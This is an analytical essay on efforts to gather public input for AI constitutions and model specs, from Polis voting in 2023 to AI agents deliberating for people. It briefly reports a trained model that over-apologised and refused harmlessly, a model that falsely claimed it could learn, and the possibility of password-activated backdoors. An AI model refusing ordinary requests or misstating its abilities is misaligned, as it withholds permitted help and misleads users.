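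The developers also ask whether the system predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so a fair voting rule could still produce an unfair result. Lynn Sanders had complained that listeners give less credit to some speakers than to others, and a model could do the same unnoticed. The developers propose letting participants see and correct the predictions. Fulay and colleagues built a button for this into their chart, whose predictions matched people's stated positions 82 per cent of the time.

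Nobody knows yet whether the method works for large groups. The 2024 experiments used groups of up to five, and the developers warn that seeking endorsement from a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables ten at a time until one statement remains. Residents could check their own table's statement more easily than a summary of 1,000 opinions. But if one person in ten holds a view and these people are spread evenly, each will sit alone at a table, and if the tables' statements omit the view, it will not reach the later stages.

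Other researchers doubt that the new tools are deliberative. Reber thinks most platforms of this kind offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools", built by engineers without a clear idea of the democratic principles they should serve. His own project would limit AI to tasks such as translating, summarising and moderating. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), introduces a new handbook. In one of its chapters, Veri, one of the inventors of the Deliberative Reason Index, and his co-authors ask how language models compare with human deliberators in holding a coherent view of the arguments and weighing trade-offs.

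*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that systems such as the Habermas Machine speed up mediation but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how many can take part. Delegation would remove that limit but serve the purpose of the exercise less well. The landowner changed his plan because the mother told him about families without cars. If their representatives had talked instead, the town might have got the same bus, but he would have had to read the transcript to learn why.

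## Public input to AI constitutions, 2023–2026

Habermas Machine participants discussed the voting age, asylum and Brexit. From 2023, developers and university researchers used related tools to ask people how AI models should behave. Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, is the largest of these experiments in which a model was trained on the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had already been holding Alignment Assemblies on public input to AI.

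### A thousand Americans and a chatbot

Anthropic's employees had written the constitution that Claude followed at the time, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, Anthropic said that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. It wanted to see what people outside the company would choose.

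*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller account. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers admitted only people who had read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in pilots without this filter many people submitted nonsense or went off topic. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Americans. The researchers assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about generative AI and discussing it.

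Participants saw the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on a website built around Polis, an open-source platform that governments and others have used to survey large groups. Each person saw short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and agreed, disagreed or passed. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, so most people did little more than the minimum.

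Participants did not have to give reasons for their votes or statements, and they could not reply to one another. They could only vote against a statement they disliked or write a rival one. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate might have produced "a more reflective public voice".

The researchers started with 21 statements of their own, because participants in a pilot without examples had been confused. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and others were deliberately contentious. Huang and colleagues think these seeds made little difference, since only the first voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the finished constitution, some merged with statements from participants. This may only mean that the researchers guessed well what most people would like.

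### How Polis finds groups and agreement

Polis groups people by their votes, not by their age, party or income. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. This gives every voter a position on a two-dimensional map. K-means clustering then places a few centres on the map, assigns each voter to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its voters, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

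Suppose six people vote on three statements. Three of them agree that an AI should put the common good before individual rights and reject the statement that it should put individual liberty first. The other three vote the opposite way. All six agree that it should be honest. The map then has three people at each end, and the vote on honesty doesn't affect anyone's position because all six voted the same way. Polis found two groups in the real data. The average participant had voted on only about an eighth of the statements the organisers kept, so each person's position was estimated from rather few votes.

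The researchers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement *s* and opinion groups *g*, it multiplies together the estimated probability that a random member of each group agrees:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

The score runs from 0, if one group entirely fails to agree, to 1, if everyone agrees. Here is how it works for 100 invented voters, with the simple share of each group standing in for the estimated probability:

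| Statement | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | All 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give clear answers | 64 agree (0.80) | 19 agree (0.95) | 83 | 0.76 |
| Never refuse a request | 80 agree (1.00) | 4 agree (0.20) | 84 | 0.20 |
| Be creative | 68 agree (0.85) | 17 agree (0.85) | 85 | 0.7225 |

The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so only the first statement would have qualified, although it has the fewest supporters. The second fails because most of the smaller group rejects it. Huang and colleagues chose the score to protect against this kind of "tyranny of the majority". The third narrowly misses because the cut-off was demanding. A statement equally popular in both groups needed the agreement of just over 85 per cent of each. If Polis had found three groups instead of two, the same cut-off would have required almost 90 per cent. Someone who passes lowers the score as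 much as someone who disagrees, so a statement that many people find unclear scores badly even if few oppose it.

Most statements scored well, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly the votes on each statement were split, using an index equal to 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. A statement that 83 per cent support and 10 per cent oppose has an index of 0.27. The median index was 0.25, and they conclude that participants broadly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. They acknowledge that people may agree about a principle and disagree about how to apply it. People who agree that "AI should be respectful", for example, may disagree about what respect requires in a particular conversation.

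### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and demands that the researchers thought a constitution could not meet. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Another wanted to keep people with criminal records from using it. The moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. They kept 275 of the 1,127 statements. Anthropic admits that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

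Two researchers had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they built the new one from the highest-scoring public statements, stopping when it also had 95 ideas. They matched the number because they wanted to change as little as possible in a training method they knew worked, and because no other cut-off was obviously right. This cut-off left out slightly more than half of the public statements.

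Some of the statements that failed had little support, including "AI should be an ordained minister" and a demand that nobody train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others divided the two groups. Huang and colleagues cite one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Both were on the list of seed statements, so the researchers had written them, not the public. A constitution chosen by this score does not include a rule on whether the collective or the individual should come first, however strongly people felt about it.

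Three researchers then merged similar statements, reducing ten about bias and objectivity, for example, to four. Anthropic says the team debated whether to do this, because keeping the duplicates would in one sense have reflected majority opinion better. But some people repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them someone else's earlier statement of it. The researchers also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

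Lastly, they turned each statement into the kind of instruction that Constitutional AI uses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, which the researchers called the Standard constitution.

The public constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides and making the model accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. It had no counterpart to Anthropic's principles against giving the impression of medical authority or against responses unsuitable for children. Some of its principles were vague ("the most good qualities", "more convenient"), and at least one was odd, favoring the response with "the least jealousy towards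 humans".

### Two models trained on different texts

Anthropic's researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps, so that any difference between the models should come from the constitutions. This took several attempts. The early models were so overcautious that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous inappropriate responses. The apologies stopped after the researchers gave the harmlessness data less weight.

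They then compared the models on several tests:

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), per cent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), per cent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, rating from paired comparisons | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rating from paired comparisons | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, which, as in chess, turn wins and losses into a scale. Raters talked to two models at once and picked the better response each time. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the Standard model's response about 53 times in 100. Both accounts of the experiment agree that the gap in harmlessness is small, but Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant", while Anthropic's earlier post reports no significant differences.

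The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test whose questions lack the information needed to answer them. A question might mention an older and a younger man and ask which of them was forgetful. A model that relies on stereotypes will choose the older man. The Public model was less biased than the Standard one on all nine characteristics tested. The improvement was especially large for disability, perhaps because of the principle about accessibility. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small".

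Public input did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. On questions from American opinion surveys, both models answered more like liberals than like conservatives, and the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, which survey respondents seldom do. If so, its answers were less like the public's because it behaved as the participants had asked.

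In individual conversations, the differences often matched particular principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained that it was real, and the Standard model said it had no view. When a user asked for a scary story about death, the Public model refused, in keeping with a principle that favoured the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it was always improving, while the Standard model correctly said that it could not learn from conversations. The public constitution favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", and the training evidently rewarded the model for claiming an ability it didn't have.

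The researchers picked these examples to bring out differences, and they had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake, since some public principles had little to do with those prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can change a model only if it applies to some of the training prompts.

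Both models were for research, and Claude's constitution remained the one that employees had curated. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle to the constitution on respect for disability rights, which came from the experiment.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI started by paying other people to design processes for public input. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's report on the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

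The ten winners built video tools for deliberation, platforms on which crowds could audit AI models, and mathematical guarantees of fair representation, among other things. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that many teams found opinions changing from day to day. It also reports that they had trouble recruiting people across digital and cultural divides and finding agreement between polarised groups. One team, Collective Dialogues, drafted policies with its participants. According to Rappler, 85 per cent of the participants supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI improves. People who took part in a deliberation session also became more confident that the public could help guide AI.

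The grants produced prototypes and lessons, but no model followed rules that the participants had written. OpenAI formed a team called Collective Alignment to build on this work. OpenAI wrote on its forum that it planned an "end-to-end process" for collecting input from outsiders and using it to train its models.

### Rankings and the Model Spec

That team published its first attempt in August 2025. By then OpenAI had the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

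OpenAI showed each participant five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Participants ranked four responses to each request and explained their ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for a good response and could add their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its reading of the document. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that another model could read the Model Spec differently, and that this one had already learned from human preference data.

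OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and tested whether it brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's explanations supported them. The automated method could handle many more people, but the researcher noticed things it missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs that someone was suicidal.

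OpenAI staff decided in an internal review which proposals to accept, also considering safety policy, the company's other plans and risks that individual participants could not see. OpenAI says that proposed changes are less likely to succeed the higher the rules they affect rank in the Model Spec's order of authority. Rules that no user can override are at the top. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a trade site, reports that the company clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI's own post explains some of its caution. A participant who judged one political message had no reason to think about a campaign sending out millions of them. The company did not ask participants whether its final wording was what they meant.

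### Criteria that other participants never saw

In January 2026, OpenAI released the criteria that the same participants had scored. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that each person rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write more. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. They therefore gave reasons in some detail, but to OpenAI rather than to one another.

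The release covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another is to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria that are compatible. For this question, they include a neutral tone, cited evidence and mention of the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

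They use the criteria to score new responses. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12 points, and one that a single author wrote and rated 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10, so one person's strong opinion gets a good deal of weight.

In a follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the group's average ordering of two responses about 75 per cent of the time. A group's average is easier to predict than one person's preference because individual tastes partly cancel out.

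OpenAI released the data for other researchers and made clear that the criteria were the participants' views, not its own. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

### Principles drawn from people's reasons

Researchers at Duke University looked for a method that could handle far more people than either company had consulted. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, Grounded Constitutional AI. A program derives the principles from things people have already written, so no new forum is needed.

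Earlier researchers had tried to infer principles from people's choices between two responses, a method called Inverse Constitutional AI. Bell and colleagues object that a choice can have many explanations. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks for English. The other politely says it doesn't understand the two words and asks for context. The evaluator preferred the second, which is also longer. From the choice alone, a program might infer a preference for detail, but the evaluator wrote that the first response came across as "a little snarky" and dismissive.

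The method therefore combines the explanations people gave for such choices in an existing dataset, HelpSteer2, with answers from the PRISM survey, in which people described the principles that any AI should follow. People judging actual responses mostly wrote about directness and correct answers, while those answering the survey wrote more about tone, fairness and safety. Bell and colleagues point out that people seldom have reason to complain about vile statements when a model already refuses to make them, so a list based only on conversations would leave out principles against them.

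A language model first rewrites each explanation or answer as one or more general principles. Another program converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles whose lists are close together. For the survey answers, the method aims to give each set of values a share of the groups proportional to the number of people who hold it, with every group representing at least three principles. A language model then summarises the most typical principles in each group. The program keeps the summaries of explanations that best predict people's choices and the summaries of survey answers that lie closest to the centre of opinion.

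When Bell and colleagues showed people the resulting constitution beside one from the earlier method, most preferred the new one, both for themselves and for governing AI in general, and thought it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. Models trained on the two did about equally well on standard tests, although the one trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. The people whose words went into the constitution had no part in choosing its contents. They had written for a dataset, and those in HelpSteer2 were explaining a choice between two responses rather than proposing a rule.

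### Anthropic's constitution of 2026

Anthropic did not use Polis again when it replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. The new constitution is a long essay instead of a list of instructions. It gives reasons for most of its guidance, because Anthropic thinks a model will apply a principle better in new situations if it is also trained on the reasons behind it. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, was the main author. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts, and the document lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models among the other contributors.

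Anthropic asked outside experts, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and earlier versions of Claude to comment on drafts. The experts could give reasons for changing the text, but Anthropic had invited them for their knowledge and did not present them as a sample of the public. After publication, it also met with religious leaders. Anthropic's staff decided the final wording.

Of these processes, the 2026 one had the most direct effect on a product, because Anthropic trains its commercial Claude models on the resulting document. Participants commented on a text that gives reasons for its positions. There were far fewer of them than in 2023, when a thousand people voted on single sentences without giving reasons. The text from that vote shaped a small research model.

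### AI agents that speak for people

In the most recent proposal, as in Habermolt, AI agents discuss a question on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that agents could join many more discussions than a person has time for. The agents could also discuss technical subjects, as well as private information that a company or government would not show to the public. The experiments concern AI safety policy, not the text of a constitution, but the method could apply to either.

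Anthis and colleagues developed a method in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts and revises a policy during the discussion. They developed the method on simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written to match the American population. In 1,000 trial discussions about governing swarms of AI agents, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

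The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task on which not everyone could be satisfied. They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chooses 25 per cent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the two budgets are 80 per cent alike. Over nearly 6,000 discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also helped, as did having an agent that ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference.

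In another experiment, 746 Americans tried three processes: discussing a budget themselves with four AI agents, having an agent discuss it for them, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They rated these 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 respectively on a scale of 1 to 10. Anthis and colleagues say that having an agent take part recovered 68 per cent of the satisfaction people gained from taking part directly rather than leaving the policy to the single system. That figure matches their results on one questionnaire, but the share works out at about 58 per cent on the 1-to-10 scale and 40 per cent in ratings made during the discussion.

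No participant talked to another person. Asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split. Most thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they spoke for themselves.

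The table compares the processes on the same points.

| Process | Who took part | What they were asked | Reasons, and to whom | Who made the final choice | What changed in a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | To vote on rules for a chatbot and propose more | None required; no replies | Researchers, using the Polis scores | A small research model; later one principle in Claude's constitution |
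| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams and their participants | To design and test democratic processes | Varied; some teams held deliberations | Each team, for its own experiment | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | To rank responses and rate criteria | Yes, to OpenAI | OpenAI's internal review | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Grounded Constitutional AI, 2026 | People who had contributed to two existing datasets | To explain choices between responses, or say what principles AI should follow | Yes, to those collecting the data | A program that groups and scores principles | Research models |
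| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic's staff and invited reviewers | To write the text or comment on drafts | Yes, to Anthropic | Anthropic | The commercial Claude models |
| Agents as representatives, 2026 | 746 US adults, and simulated people | To divide a safety budget | Yes, to AI agents | The AI system that drafts the policy | Nothing |

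## Judging AI constitution processes by the standard of reciprocity

In 2023 Anthropic let a thousand people vote on a constitution without asking for their reasons. Its 2026 constitution gives many reasons, but the public did not vote on it. Gutmann and Thompson's theory offers a way to compare these shortcomings, but it may not apply to developers. They wrote about laws that citizens impose on one another. A developer's rules for its model are not laws, users who dislike them can stop using the model, and the people who use Claude in Denmark and Brazil do not share a government.

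### Whether developers owe the public reasons

If people owe each other reciprocity because they force rules on one another, a developer doesn't owe it to a user who can switch to another chatbot, and only needs to keep that user as a customer.

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks this understates what such systems do. He calls some of them "automatic authorities" because they largely determine "what we may know, what we may have, and what our options will be". Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, builds on Lazar's argument. Search engines and chatbots affect what people learn about voting and vaccines, platforms decide whose posts spread, and governments use machine learning in tax audits, immigration and criminal justice. Abiri concludes that some companies have as much power as states, so public rules should bind their models too. In his later essay, he points out that social media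 gave far more people an audience, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard.

These examples are too different to support a single conclusion. If a benefits office uses a model to reject a claim, reciprocity plainly applies, but the duty falls on the office. Gutmann held that a government which pays private bodies to run its schools stays responsible for how they treat children. By the same reasoning, the office cannot excuse a refusal by saying that a company wrote the model's rules. The case for such a duty is much weaker when someone has chosen a chatbot to help with her letters.

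Many uses fall between these two, as when an employer installs a model for its staff or a school for its pupils. People also have fewer models to choose from than it may seem. Carlsmith (2026), one of the writers of Claude's constitution, counts only three or four leading developers in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he worries that building the best models costs too much for many more to compete. So it seems best to treat the duty as a matter of degree. The harder it is for people to avoid a model, or even to find out that someone is using one on them, the stronger its developer's duty to give them reasons for its rules.

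The lack of a common government is a separate problem. Under Gutmann and Thompson's principle of accountability, an American company could owe a Brazilian user an explanation. But she and a Danish user share no legislature or court where they could challenge it, and Gutmann and Thompson rely on such institutions to keep decisions open to revision.

Gutmann and Thompson did not apply reciprocity to AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference from their theory. According to Abiri, Lazar reaches a similar duty on different grounds, holding that those who design and deploy automatic authorities owe people enough reasons for a reasonable person to judge whether they are governed legitimately. Abiri is mainly concerned with legitimacy in the sociological sense. He calls his proposal a thought experiment that depends on two plausible but unproven premises, that AI will greatly change who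 holds power and that training on a constitution does what developers claim. If the second is false, even a well-justified constitution would have little effect on anyone.

### Questions for a constitution

Gutmann and Thompson's definition of deliberative democracy suggests most of the questions to ask about a process, and their principle of accountability adds the question of who took part. They have no rule about recording dissent, but the need for one follows fairly naturally from provisionality, since a dispute is hard to reopen if no one recorded it.

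| Question | Public experiment, 2023 | Claude's constitution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone give reasons? | Participants did not; the researchers explained their method | Yes, for most of the guidance |
| Can the people affected understand and assess them? | The votes came with no reasons to assess | Largely, though the text addresses Claude |
| Did anyone have to answer objections? | No | No |
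| Who took part? | 1,002 American adults | Anthropic's staff, invited experts and Claude models |
| Did the result bind anyone? | No; it shaped a small research model | In effect, users of the main Claude models |
| Can people who object reopen it? | No | Only by persuading Anthropic |
| Does the text record dissent? | No | It records its authors' own doubts |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does best on giving reasons, but it gives them to an unusual audience. Anthropic writes that the primary audience is Claude and that it chose precision over accessibility. The document is 84 pages long (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Carlsmith says that Anthropic explains itself partly to give Claude a rational basis for complying. Reciprocity, however, requires Anthropic to give its reasons to the people who have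 to live with the model's behaviour.

That is a smaller problem than it sounds, because people can assess a reason addressed to someone else. Claude's constitution says Claude should not tell even white lies, and Carlsmith defends strict honesty by arguing that AI systems may become able to manipulate people at will. A nurse can understand this argument without any training in computer science. She may reply that a kind lie to a dying man does not manipulate him in a way he would mind. Unlike the 2023 vote, the constitution gives her a reason to argue with, but nobody has to answer her.

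Anthropic publishes its constitution so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended, make informed choices and give useful feedback, according to a passage reproduced on Longterm Wiki. The company is still free to ignore that feedback. An article in Lawfare points out that no independent body settles disputes over what an AI constitution means, as a court does for a legal constitution.

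At first, the public could not read the reasons in Claude's constitution. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on that document. Anthropic officially released the constitution on 21 January 2026. In it, the company says that the text doesn't fully fit some models it builds for specialised uses. Gutmann and Thompson's principle of publicity allows exceptions if someone justifies them in public, and Anthropic at least discloses this one.

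The 2023 experiment was far more inclusive in who took part, but its filter for familiarity with AI left out many people whom a model might affect without their choice. Similarly, few of Oregon's Medicaid patients came to the meetings about their own treatment.

### A statement that divided the voters

One of the researchers' example statements from 2023, that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, illustrates the difference between counting votes and exchanging reasons. The two opinion groups split on it, so its score fell below the cut-off and the researchers left it out. The finished constitution therefore gives no guidance on the question and does not record the disagreement.

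Users will still raise the question with a model trained on this constitution. Suppose a user in quarantine asks for help applying for leave to attend her sister's wedding. People who put the common good first might want the model to mention the other guests' health, while people who put liberty first might want it to help her fill in the form and leave the rest to her. The model has to respond, and its response will come from other principles or from habits it picked up in earlier training, which no participant voted on. Gutmann and Thompson make a similar argument about abortion, that taking a question out of politics does not produce a neutral answer to it.

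Leaving the statement out spared the smaller group from being overruled. It also looks like an economy of moral disagreement, since it rejects little of either side's position, but economising depends on knowing what the other side objects to. Some people may have voted against the statement because they feared for free speech, and others because they thought a chatbot should not weigh anybody's rights. If they had been able to explain, someone might have proposed that the model mention serious risks to other people and then help with anything legal. Perhaps both groups would have accepted that. The participants could write rival statements, but they had to guess why others had objected.

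### Votes without reasons, and reasons without votes

Votes alone have the advantages of reaching many people cheaply, counting each person once, and coming to an end. They also provide evidence that an author working alone doesn't have. Gutmann and Thompson want theorists to test their conclusions on actual people, and after the 2023 vote, for example, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to Claude's own constitution. But a vote count cannot show whether people approved of a rule for a good reason or out of a shared prejudice, and it gives the losers no reasons they could assess.

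Expert authorship with published reasons has nearly the opposite merits. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publishes its Model Spec because people should be able to understand and discuss the choices that shape a model's behaviour. Carlsmith adds an argument about power. If a company must publish its constitution and every change to it, and the text forbids the model to help even the company do certain things, the public can notice when the company tries to remove those limits. If Anthropic replaced the text with an instruction to obey its chief executive, Carlsmith says, people would see this and could protest.

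He admits that this alarm could fail because the company hides the change or because people notice it and do nothing. Much of a model's behaviour depends on training data and techniques that companies keep private, so a model could have a password-activated back door even if the published text is sound. Where the constitution relies on the model's good judgement instead of a rule, readers often cannot predict what the model will do. In terms of reciprocity, outsiders can assess the reasons for the rules but cannot check whether the rules actually govern the model.

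Belshaw, who writes the blog *Open Thinkering*, separates open licensing from open governance. Anthropic let anyone copy and reuse its constitution without asking permission, but he is troubled by who decided what it says. When it published Claude's 2023 constitution, Anthropic itself acknowledged that the selection of principles reflected its own choices as designers. It said that it hoped "to increase participation in designing constitutions", but three years later its staff still wrote the text.

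Carlsmith told his audience at Yale Law School that a very small number of people write AI constitutions. He said Anthropic was "flying by the seat of our pants" and called this an unacceptable way to form the values of such powerful systems. He listed several remedies, including letting users adjust a model, consulting experts and the public, and having companies try different constitutions, but he thinks first of law made by elected governments. If a constitution ought to reflect the democratic will, he said, "actual democracy is a much better place to look" than a focus group.

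Gutmann and Thompson would agree with part of this. Legislators can bind a developer and be voted out, unlike the people who voted on Polis. But a legislature can pass a law on a party vote after a poor debate, and its authority to bind does not show that it gave anyone an acceptable reason for the law. Carlsmith also points out that American voters could take a full part in writing these documents and still leave out most of the people whose lives are at stake.

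### Drafting by a political community

Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* works out what a democratic process might look like. He thinks AI systems lack legitimacy because of two deficits. One is the opacity deficit, which is that people cannot follow how a complex model reaches its decisions. A published constitution helps with the system as a whole, because people can debate the principles behind it, but it does little to explain an individual decision. If a model places a patient behind someone else, she can learn from the constitution that the model should be fair, but not why she has to wait.

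The political community deficit is that the rules do not come from a people who see themselves as having written them. Abiri compares Claude's constitution with Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts as a court would. However careful its procedure, the Board applies a company's standards to users who had no part in making them. Abiri regards the word "constitution" as a bid for legitimacy, since new organisations often copy the forms of respected ones. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that the word should not matter and that OpenAI's "Model Spec" would do as well. Abiri's objection would still apply under that name, because it concerns who writes the rules.

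His remedy has four stages, borrowed from scholars who liken constitution-making to an hourglass. The government first educates the public about AI. People then put forward ideas and worries at hearings, in citizens' assemblies or online. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text in private. Finally, the public debates and ratifies the draft, perhaps by referendum. Developers would have to train every model in that jurisdiction above a certain size or capability on the ratified text. The state could enforce this with fines, or by protecting compliant developers from some lawsuits.

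Abiri adds special courts because general principles leave so much open. Suppose the constitution forbids discrimination and a lending system turns down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Someone brings a case, the court rules that the system broke the principle, and developers include the ruling in the training data for later models. A model could then cite the rulings closest to its own decision, and people could argue that those rulings did not apply.

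By the questions in the table, this is a large improvement. The resulting constitution binds developers, the public takes part at the start and end of the process, and anyone with a grievance can go to court to challenge how a principle is interpreted. Private drafting can be consistent with publicity if the drafters later explain their decisions. Ratification is the weak point, because a referendum gives people one vote on the whole document, and a majority could approve it without giving the minority its reasons.

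In his later essay, Abiri partly repairs this. He wants public bodies to publish statements of reasons that explain how they traded one value against another. They would have to consider proposals from the public and either adopt them or justify rejecting them, and anyone could petition for a change and expect a reply. Of the proposals for AI constitutions described here, this duty to respond comes closest to what Gutmann and Thompson ask of lawmakers.

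Abiri expects different communities to write very different constitutions. This fits his view that legitimacy depends on recognition, but it does not protect minorities within a community. Fu, Xu and Zhang, whose research he cites, found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents in China more willing to see government policies as legitimate, even the censorship of online speech. A country could educate its citizens, hold hearings, and ratify by a large majority a rule that models must not describe an unpopular religion sympathetically. The rule might well be legitimate in the sociological sense, but Gutmann's principle of nonrepression would condemn it for the same reason it condemns the town's vote to purge its school libraries. Abiri's procedure therefore needs limits like those she placed on majorities.

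Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* makes a milder proposal that would not compel every developer. The American government would buy only models trained to a Council's constitutions. Developers could refuse and lose the contracts, or sell other models trained to different standards, although private buyers might come to prefer the approved ones. This fits the argument about degrees rather well, because it would put public rules on the models that public agencies use, where the duty to justify is clearest, and leave the person who wants help with her letters free to choose.

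### An assembly for the whole world

None of these national schemes includes people outside the country that writes the rules. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and governments. Such an assembly is a mini-public, a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and report. Landemore and Tang want it to help settle how fast companies develop the most powerful models. Having it write an AI constitution would go beyond their proposal.

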